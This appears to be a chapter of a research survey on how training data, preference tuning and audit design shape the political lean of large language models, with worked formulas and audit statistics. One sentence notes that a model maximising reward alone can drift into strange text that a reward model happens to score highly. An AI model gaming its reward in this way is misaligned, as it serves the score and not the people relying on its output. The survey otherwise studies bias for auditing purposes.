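Researchers can search for text whose origin they already know instead of judging the lean of every document. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for China in *State media control influences large language models*. They began with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, then added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both sets "state-coordinated media".

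They then looked for copies in CulturaX, an open training collection with about 189 million Chinese documents. They accepted partial matches because a web page usually contains menus and advertisements as well as an article. They compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same sequences), and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked this threshold on pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

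By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. The overall rate therefore understates how common this wording is in training text on the subjects the government cares about most. However, most matching documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, so the 1.64% figure can't be read as a share of words.

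Only 12% of the matching documents came from websites the researchers could identify as government or news sites. The wording had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of it. State outlets also often publish without a paywall, while many independent publishers try to stop AI companies from collecting their articles. Both practices raise the state's share of the text that is free to collect, even if no official has thought about language models.

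Companies that build commercial chatbots may filter their training text differently from CulturaX, which is an open collection. To test commercial models, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

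A model might complete a slogan correctly because there is only one natural way to finish it. The researchers measured how many different endings each opening had in CulturaX and found more variety for the state-coordinated phrases than for the others, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. Under a stricter definition of a matching ending, the rates fell by about half. The five models were from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers got similar results with the newest models available when the paper came out.

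Models memorise only a small part of their training text, so a figure of 3–10% is strong evidence that the text included the wording. It doesn't show how much of the text consisted of that wording, or whether the wording changed any answers.

### Training a model on different text

To test whether training text changes a model's answers, researchers continue pretraining an existing model on chosen documents and compare the result with the original. Feng et al. (2023) used this method in an early study that traced political opinions from training data into language models, and from there into systems that detect hate speech and misinformation.

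Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its training on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then gave each copy the same short training in answering questions, mostly in English. They asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the extra text made no difference, the copy's answer would be rated more favourable half the time. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the copy's answer was rated more favourable almost 80% of the time.

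That figure would be hard to interpret on its own. People writing in Chinese may describe China more warmly than people writing in English, so any Chinese text might have shifted the model. The researchers therefore trained a second version on ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding those that resembled state-coordinated media. They trained a third on newspaper articles that did not follow a government script but matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length. This let them test whether Chinese news on such subjects has the same effect without a script.

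All three versions became more favourable to the government, but the one trained on scripted articles changed most. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the web-page version both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid, while the scripted version answered that China is a democracy. Scripted text therefore had an effect beyond that of Chinese text or Chinese news in general, but the articles were matched only on broad topics, so some of the gap may reflect differences in subject. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap shows only the effect of scripting and probably understates the effect of state control as a whole.

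The result of almost 80% measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. A slight change of tone in most answers could produce it, though the autocracy example shows that some changes were large. The experiment also placed the state media at the end of training, and models tend to be influenced most by what they have seen last. A company would normally mix such articles in with everything else, which might weaken their influence. The effect shrank when the question-answering training was in Chinese instead of English, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

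The extra training affected other languages too, most strongly those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. The researchers' three remaining studies use differences between languages to look for the same influence in commercial chatbots.

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the left-right divide in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained copies of two Qwen3 models on articles about the same 52,304 subjects, taken either from Wikipedia or from the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia. The trained models then debated simulated users from across the political spectrum, and judge models recorded how often the trained models accepted a user's argument.

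After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted arguments from left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than those from right-leaning users. After training on Grokipedia, the gap nearly disappeared, at −1.2 points. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. The subjects were the same, so the change must come from how the two encyclopedias cover them, which could include differences in style and length as well as politics.

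These experiments show that a modest amount of text can shift a finished model's lean, but not that the original lean came from the original training text. To show that, researchers would have to train several models from scratch on different mixes of documents and compare them, which Waight and colleagues rule out as too expensive for large models. Still, the experiments and the correlations together make it very likely that at least part of the lean comes from training text.

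### How uneven coverage produces geographic bias

A model can also come to lean towards a country without being trained on persuasive articles about it. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that 51.3% of the content in C4, a widely used collection of web text, is hosted in the United States, followed by India with 3.4%. India has about four times as many people, so the United States has roughly 60 times as much text per person. Server location is an imperfect guide to where text comes from, since an Indian newspaper may well use an American server, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

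The question "What did the Supreme Court decide about bail?" doesn't name a country. Suppose 60% of the relevant training documents are about the American court, 20% about the Indian one and 20% about the British one. A model that has learned these proportions will treat the American court as the most likely subject. If it picked a court at random in those proportions, 60% of its answers would be about the American court.

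Chatbots often favour likely words more strongly than that. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Squaring 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, which rescale to 82%, 9% and 9%. At a temperature close to zero, almost every answer is about the American court. The lean has been amplified from 60% in the training text to 82% or more, even though nobody involved had any preference about courts. Real models choose one piece of a word at a time, so the actual numbers would differ. A chatbot that takes the user's location into account could avoid the problem.

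Auditors can measure this effect by comparing how often a model names each country with an expected rate, or baseline. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) describes a method from earlier research that takes a baseline, such as each country's share of the world's English speakers, and lists the countries the model names less often than that by at least a chosen factor. If a country has 3% of those speakers but appears in 0.5% of the model's answers, the model names it one-sixth as often as expected. The choice of baseline also matters here, because a list based on population would look quite different from one based on English speakers.

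Scarce text also gives a model less information to use when a question does name the country. Its training data may include thousands of articles about a governor's race in Texas but only a handful about one in Nigeria, perhaps mostly by foreign correspondents. Earlier research cited in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models asked to rank places were biased against poorer ones, on both subjective and objective topics. Thin coverage could explain part of this, but so could what media in richer countries choose to write about poorer ones.

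The amount of text in each language also matters, since a model that answers in Hindi or Arabic may draw on a different and much smaller set of documents. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried five ways of prompting nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language was particularly effective at shifting their stances. The paper takes this as a sign that pretraining text plays a key role, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because tuning can also differ between languages.

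The countries with the least text are often the hardest to audit. *AtlasNLP* (2026) counted the datasets that language researchers have published about each country for training and testing their systems. It found none for 39 of 197 countries, and ten or fewer for 121. The real coverage is probably somewhat better, because only 18% of the datasets in the count state which country they represent. Even so, an auditor checking a chatbot's answers about politics in one of those 39 countries may have to write the test questions and find people to label the answers.

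## How preference tuning strengthens an existing lean

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers train it first on example conversations and then on raters' comparisons of answers. The second step, preference tuning, can affect political answers even if the raters have no political aim. In effect, the standard method multiplies the model's existing odds of giving an answer by the raters' odds of preferring it. If the model has already picked up a lean from its training text and the raters lean the same way, the tuned model can lean further than either.

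### What preference tuning maximises

A model that chases reward alone may drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the base model after its training on example conversations. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

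The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the tuned model gives. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. The developer chooses β, the weight given to this distance relative to the reward. The lower β is, the more the reward can change the model.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, A and B. Moving a tiny amount of probability from B to A changes the average reward in proportion to A's reward minus B's. It changes the penalty in proportion to β times the difference between two logarithms, log(A's new probability ÷ its old one) and log(B's new probability ÷ its old one). At the best compromise the gain equals the cost, and rearranging gives:

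new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((A's reward − B's reward) ÷ β)

Here "exp" means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power in brackets. The general solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state as a theorem, has the same form for any number of answers:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

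A small tilt can become a large one because the odds grow exponentially with the difference in reward. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the odds of A over B rise 2.7-fold at β = 1, 7.4-fold at β = 0.5 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same solution.

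### Multiplying two leans

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons under the assumption that the raters' odds of preferring A to B equal exp(A's reward − B's reward). This equals the factor in the solution when β = 1, so the new odds are then the old odds times the raters' odds. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this two-answer case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show how the starting model's bias survives tuning.

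For example, suppose the starting model gives a left-leaning answer 60% of the time and a right-leaning answer 40% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If 60% of raters also prefer the left-leaning answer, the new odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% to 31%. If the model and the raters both split 70/30, the result is 84/16. The table adds cases in which the model and the raters disagree.

| Starting model (left/right) | Raters (left/right) | Tuned model at β = 1 |
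|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 69/31 |
| 70/30 | 70/30 | 84/16 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 50/50 |
| 99/1 | 30/70 | 98/2 |

In the second row, the tuned model leans 9 points further left than both the starting model and the raters, so tuning has amplified the lean relative to either baseline. But raters who lean right reduce the lean, and evenly split raters don't change it. The rule would strengthen a rightward lean in the same way.

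A lower β gives the raters' preferences more weight. If the model leans left 60% of the time and raters prefer the left-leaning answer 60% of the time, the tuned model leans left 77% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1. Developers can reduce the effect by stopping training before it reaches this solution, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the solution itself is still biased.

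*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a prior belief, the starting model, with new evidence, the reward. This can make sense for factual questions. If a claim starts out 50% likely, and the testimony of either of two independent witnesses would alone raise that to 60%, both together raise it to 69%. But if 60% of people favour a tax, finding the same 60/40 split in a second group doesn't justify presenting the tax favourably 69% of the time. The training text and the raters may also come from the same society, in which case multiplying them counts the same lean twice.

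### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the tuned model practically ignores a minority preference. Removing the penalty can cause this. If 51% of raters prefer A and 49% prefer B, A earns a slightly higher reward, and a model that only maximises reward will give A every time.

Collapse can also happen with the penalty in place if the starting model is already very one-sided. In the last row of the table, 70% of raters prefer the right-leaning answer, yet the tuned model gives it only 2% of the time. If the starting model never gave that answer, no finite reward could make the tuned model give it, because the reward only scales the starting probability, which would be zero.

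The distortion remains even with a perfect reward model. In all five rows of the table, the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, but tuning multiplies the odds from that split by the starting model's own odds. At β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters only if the starting model was evenly split. More ratings or more careful raters would make the reward model more accurate, but they wouldn't remove this distortion.

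Xiao and colleagues tested how one-sided real starting models are by having two small ones, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. The starting models usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more moderate. Answer length probably explains much of this one-sidedness. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer is far less likely than a short one whatever its content. A political lean depends on the total probability of all the left-leaning answers and all the right-leaning ones, and these totals can be nearly equal when the probabilities within individual pairs are not.

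The researchers also tried a penalty that leaves out the starting model, so that the solution matches the raters' preferences. OPT-1.3B then stopped writing natural text, because nothing kept its output close to ordinary language. A compromise kept the starting model as a guide to which text is natural, and it brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward models' preferences than standard tuning did.

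### Raters prefer familiar text

Even raters with no political preference may strengthen a lean if they like familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people judge familiar, easily processed statements to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* when it affects ratings, and model it by splitting the reward into two parts:

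reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on a vast amount of text gives ordinary phrasing a high probability. The weight α measures how much raters care about familiarity. Putting this reward into the solution above, with the base model as the starting model, adds a factor of exp((α ÷ β) × log(probability)), which is the same as the probability raised to the power α ÷ β. The solution already contains the probability once, so the result is:

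new probability = (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β), rescaled as before

If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out, and any positive α then shifts probability from the rare answers to the common ones.

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 (both ±0.07). This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, though equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may also assign higher probability to clear text.

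With α = 0.57, the power is 2.1 at β = 0.5 and 6.7 at β = 0.1. If the base model splits 60/40 between two equally good answers, a power of 2.1 changes the split to about 70/30, and a power of 6.7 changes it to about 94/6. These powers are only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per piece of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and because β differs between developers.

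The formula also sharpens the probabilities of individual texts, not the total for each opinion. Suppose left-leaning answers have a 60% share, split among six wordings at 10% each, and right-leaning answers have 40%, split between two stock phrases at 20% each. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities reduces the left-leaning share to 43%. Typicality bias favours the side with more standard phrasing, which isn't always the side with more text. It reliably strengthens the existing lean only if both sides vary their wording about equally.

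When Zhang and colleagues asked chatbots to name a US state, they repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers instead asked for a list of states with probabilities, the average over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The chatbots could still reproduce the frequencies in training text fairly accurately, but their direct answers exaggerated the most common states. The test doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of the sampling temperature.

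### Reward models have leans of their own

Developers usually build a reward model by training a language model further on ratings, so the reward model starts with whatever the language model has learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of that earlier learning in ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

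The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The researchers found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma chat models, and in the base models before any tuning.

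Ten public reward models could differ because their developers used different ratings, so the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical ratings and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In other runs, largely removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

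A lean in the base model can therefore affect the tuned model twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. Suppose the raters split evenly, but the reward model has inherited a slight 55/45 preference for left-leaning answers. A starting model at 60/40 would then end up at about 65/35, even though no rater favoured the left.

This example assumes that political leans carry over in the same way, which Christian and colleagues did not test directly. Among moral words, the Llama-based models favoured those about authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based models favoured those about care, loyalty and sanctity. This difference doesn't correspond clearly to left and right. Still, inheritance would help explain the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained on plain facts.

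### Who the raters are and what they judge

The feedback used in preference tuning often comes from a model rather than from people. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Drifts* that developers often use synthetic answers and have an existing reward model score them. Of the two widely used datasets they tested, UltraFeedback contains AI ratings, while HH-RLHF contains human judgements of which answer is more helpful or less harmful. Some of the comparisons used to train OLMo 3 come from GPT models. A model that rates answers can pass on its own lean, and can do so far more consistently than a crowd of people would.

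Raters have to interpret helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness, even though these are not political criteria. Two people can agree that an answer about immigration should be helpful but disagree about whether it helps to mention crime. Xiao and colleagues cite two early projects in which trained raters disagreed 23% and 37% of the time, across all kinds of questions.

A single reward score doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or are each undecided. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer the left-leaning answer and 40 always prefer the right-leaning one. Now suppose all 100 are undecided and pick the left-leaning answer 60% of the time. Both groups produce the same comparisons and therefore the same reward model, although the first contains a large minority with firm views. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons between two answers can't distinguish such groups,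 and that telling them apart requires rankings of at least three answers.

In practice, raters may seldom choose between different political stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually took nearly the same stance and differed mostly in length, tone and style. If both answers to a question about abortion are equally cautious, the rater's choice teaches the model very little about which stance to take on abortion.

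### Measurements before and after tuning

Bhatia and colleagues measured stances directly at each stage of training. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models, saved copies along the way, and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or were neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 92%.

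The largest changes came from training on example conversations, before preference tuning began. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a GPT model, a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, its share of neutral answers barely changed, but its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views, but the changes match their content, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

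The researchers report that preference tuning on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed little. This is true of most of their results, but on climate change, support rose by 20 points with the standard reward-model method and by 27 points with SimPO, which doesn't use the starting model. With DPO it rose by only 1 point.

To test what happens when raters do express a political preference, the researchers created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When DPO consistently rewarded support for immigration, which the model already favoured, support rose by 53 points. When it consistently rewarded opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing immigration. The standard method hardly moved the model in either direction unless the researchers lowered β. Preference tuning can therefore strongly amplify a stance, but these pairs were far more political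 than the ones developers normally use.

Comparisons of base models with their finished chat versions give mixed results. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier, mostly American research in which the tuned versions leaned further left. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), a bias score that ignores direction rose after tuning from 12.8 to 28.7 in one Llama model and from 9.2 to 9.4 in another. Even the larger rise could be due to chance, because the two scores have standard errors of 5.7 and 14.0. In an OLMo model the score fell from 50.8 to 46.0, but the base version had answered "no" to every question, so its score is weak evidence of political bias.

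That last case points to a general problem with comparing base and tuned models. Base models follow instructions poorly, and a model that answers erratically will often look neutral on average. If tuning only makes its answers more consistent, its measured lean will grow even though its underlying preference hasn't changed. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stances pointed the same way at every stage and differed only in strength. Tuning didn't create these stances, but the signal in the base model was weak, so it is hard to say how much tuning strengthened them.

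Tuning can also reduce a lean. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in otherwise identical sentences and found that the names biased tuned models' judgements less than base models' judgements.

Under the formula, tuning can also narrow a lean, because it strengthens whatever raters reward, which may be balance. Suppose a starting model gives a left-leaning answer 30% of the time, a right-leaning one 20% and a balanced one 50%, and raters prefer the balanced answer to either slanted one by two to one. At β = 1, the tuned model's answers are 20% left-leaning, 13% right-leaning and 67% balanced. The gap between left and right shrinks from 10 points to about 7, although 60% of the slanted answers still lean left.

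### Whether tuning always narrows the answers

If tuning favours the most common answers, a tuned model should also give less varied answers than its base model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the variety of OLMo 2's answers fell at each of three tuning stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, using several versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks.

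The ordinary chat version kept 34% of the base model's variety. It lost 38 percentage points in training on example conversations, 23 in direct preference optimization (DPO) and 5 in a final stage of reinforcement learning. The version that reasons before answering lost 62 points at the first stage and almost nothing afterwards, probably because its example answers came from two other models. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code, kept 93%. The loss therefore depends heavily on the training data, and reinforcement learning doesn't always cause it.

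The answers became more alike in meaning but not in vocabulary. An auditor who sees ten differently worded answers about tariffs could easily think the chatbot offers a range of views when all ten make the same argument. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the chat version's answers on contested topics contradicted one another less than before, which suggests that its stances had narrowed too. The reasoning version's answers still contradicted one another, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of views or incoherence.

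Collapse isn't universal, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four tuned models with people who had answered three large social and political surveys. For three of the models, two of the model's answers to the same question were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers. On programming tasks, some models gave more varied solutions than people did. After further training on enough real survey answers, all four models came close to the human level of variety. This further training used examples rather than preference tuning, so the result doesn't contradict the formula, but it does show that the narrowing can be reversed.

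### Tuning towards a chosen view

A company can also use tuning to shift a model's lean on purpose. It can reward balance, as in the consistency training described earlier, or its owner could have it reward his own opinions. If the starting model gives left-leaning answers 60% of the time and the owner's raters pick the right-leaning answer in nine comparisons out of ten, the tuned model will give left-leaning answers 14% of the time at β = 1.

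*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tuned copies of two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, towards left-wing or right-wing positions and tested them in five Western languages. The models' opinions shifted in all five, mostly without significant differences between languages. Tuning towards the right had a much stronger effect, because the models already leaned left and had little room to move further that way. But in opinionated summaries on the same policy issues, almost all the models still leaned left. This included most of the models tuned to the right, though they leaned less than the others.

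## Testing what chatbots say on contested topics

Nobody can reliably predict a finished chatbot's lean from how its developer trained it, so auditors test it by asking questions. They choose topics, write prompts, reword and reverse them, repeat each one, score the answers and estimate the uncertainty of the result. A poor choice at any step can make a neutral chatbot appear to lean or hide a real lean.

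### Choosing topics

Voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters with parties, are a convenient source of topics because they record each party's position. But their editors tend to pick issues that divide the parties, and Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that such issues make a chatbot's political lean look larger. OpenAI drew the 100 topics for its own test from the platforms of the major US parties, which leave out issues that both parties would rather not discuss, and from cultural issues such as parenting.

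For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started instead from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 on political issues and condensed these into 212 topics. The list reflects what people ask about, but it includes 25 topics, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which most people want a chatbot to be consistently negative. An auditor who didn't separate these from topics like gun control would overstate how often the chatbot takes sides on contested issues.

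Topics can also overlap. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election on 107 issues, 97 of them from three voting-advice questionnaires. One statement calls for lower taxes and another for lower taxes on income, so a model's stance on taxes counts at least twice. The list also includes the question "How does AI affect society?", which nobody can support or oppose.

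### Questionnaires and open-ended tasks

The simplest prompt is a questionnaire statement with a fixed set of answers. Early audits often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the Political Compass quiz to ten models of the time. Without an instruction to choose, four of the ten never picked one of the options, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63 argued both sides. To get a score, researchers therefore had to force a choice, as ten of the twelve earlier studies did. At the most extreme, Röttger and colleagues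 told the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it didn't pick an option. An answer obtained this way is poor evidence of what an ordinary user would read.

The format also affected which side the models took. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for a blog post or similar text with a clear stance, each model switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the 62 statements. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. On economic issues, about two-thirds of the changes were from left to right. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a questionnaire can mismeasure both the strength and the direction of a model's stance.

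*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This is a fair argument for using the quiz to rank models or to compare one model before and after tuning, but a much weaker one for treating the score as a measure of what users see.

A Danish study from early 2026 tested both the models' own political positions and their voting advice. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, researchers had the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots respond to statements from voting-advice questionnaires. The answers placed all of them at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. The researchers then asked chatbots to recommend parties to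 fictitious voters with views copied from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance disproportionately often, but also the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

An auditor using only the questionnaire would not have predicted the extra recommendations for Liberal Alliance. The second test can also be scored for accuracy, since a good adviser would usually match a Venstre candidate's views with Venstre. A chatbot that fails to do this may simply have learned too little about Danish parties, which is plausible because most of the models were trained mainly on English-language text.

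Open-ended tasks are closer to real use. For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues turned real requests for writing help into 3,916 templates, keeping users' misspellings, as in "write me a poeem about". Bruinsma and colleagues translated 77 of these templates into Swedish, covering formats from policy briefs to Instagram captions. They combined each template with 107 issues and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), which produced 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

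However, some of these tasks call for one-sided text. A model that writes a one-sided manifesto has done what the user asked, so an auditor should report manifestos separately from summaries. IssueBench also checked 500 political prompts from real users and found that only 22.6% were requests for help with writing, so an audit of news answers needs plain questions too, such as the one about tariffs.

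### Rewording and reversing prompts

Small changes in wording can shift a chatbot's measured position. In the Political Compass experiment, asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. An auditor who uses a single wording can't tell how much of the result is due to that wording.

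Testing a chatbot with both a claim and its opposite helps show whether it has a fixed political lean or tends to agree with the prompt. *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of four chatbots by the American startup Forum AI, included the prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT sided with whichever version it received, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both versions without endorsing either. If the audit had used only one version, ChatGPT would have appeared right-wing on the first or left-wing on the second.

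Researchers in the Swedish study scored each text from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments for it). When the framing was neutral, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. The prompts' wording probably explains much of this, since the paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

Two of the proposals on gender point in opposite political directions. On introducing a third legal gender, the five models other than Grok scored +0.83 on average. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, they scored +0.79. If the two proposals were exact opposites, half the difference between the scores would measure the lean and half the sum would measure the tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes:

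| | Third legal gender | Repeal of the act | Progressive lean | Tendency to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −0.46 | +1.92 | −1.19 | 0.73 |
| Other five models | +0.83 | +0.79 | +0.02 | 0.81 |

An auditor who tested only the first proposal would have called the five models progressive on gender, but their answers to the second cancel nearly all of that lean. Grok agrees about as readily as the others but has a strong conservative lean. These figures are rough because the two proposals aren't exact opposites.

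### How many times to repeat a prompt

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Bruinsma and colleagues avoided most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero and sending each prompt once. But a low temperature can exaggerate a lean, as with the earlier question about the Supreme Court. For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and collected five answers per prompt, which shows more of the range users might see.

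Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot's answers to one prompt lean left more than half the time, leaving out neutral answers. If the true share is p, the number of repeats needed is roughly:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lean. For p = 0.6, the required sample size is ((0.98 + 0.41) ÷ 0.1)², or about 194.

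| True share of left-leaning answers | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Repeating a single prompt five or ten times can reveal only a very strong lean on that prompt. Even 194 repeats of a prompt about the death penalty don't show how a chatbot leans on taxes.

### Why paraphrases are not separate topics

Auditors often enlarge their samples by paraphrasing the same questions. Suppose an auditor tests five topics in 100 wordings each, and the chatbot leans left on three topics and right on two, whatever the wording. The auditor has 500 answers but effectively only five observations, because the wording never changes the lean. Treating all 500 answers as independent gives a result of 60% leaning left, with a margin of error of about 4 points, which greatly overstates the evidence for a left lean. A chatbot that was equally likely to lean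 either way on each topic would lean left on at least three of the five half the time.

With T topics, W wordings of each and R repeats of each wording, the variance of the average score is:

topic variance ÷ T + wording variance ÷ (T × W) + repeat variance ÷ (T × W × R)

More repeats shrink only the last term, and more wordings shrink only the last two. The table shows the margin of error for 1,000 answers scored from −1 (right) to +1 (left), assuming for illustration that scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between topics, 0.2 between wordings and 0.4 between repeats.

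| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 topics, 10 wordings, 10 repeats | ±0.31 |
| 100 topics, 10 wordings, 1 repeat | ±0.10 |
| All 1,000 answers wrongly treated as independent | ±0.04 |

With ten topics, even a million repeats would leave the margin at about ±0.31. The topic term is needed only if the auditor wants to generalise to other topics. An auditor who cares only about ten particular ballot measures can leave it out, and more wordings and repeats will then narrow the margin.

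Bruinsma and colleagues sensibly average all the texts on an issue into one score before comparing models with parties, which leaves 97 observations per model instead of thousands. They also use a stricter significance threshold because they make 28 comparisons between parties for each model. Without that correction, about one in twenty comparisons would look significant by chance.

### Scoring against parties and voters

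The Swedish researchers compared each model's scores with the positions of eight parties, coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. It also differed most from the other models, especially on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03.

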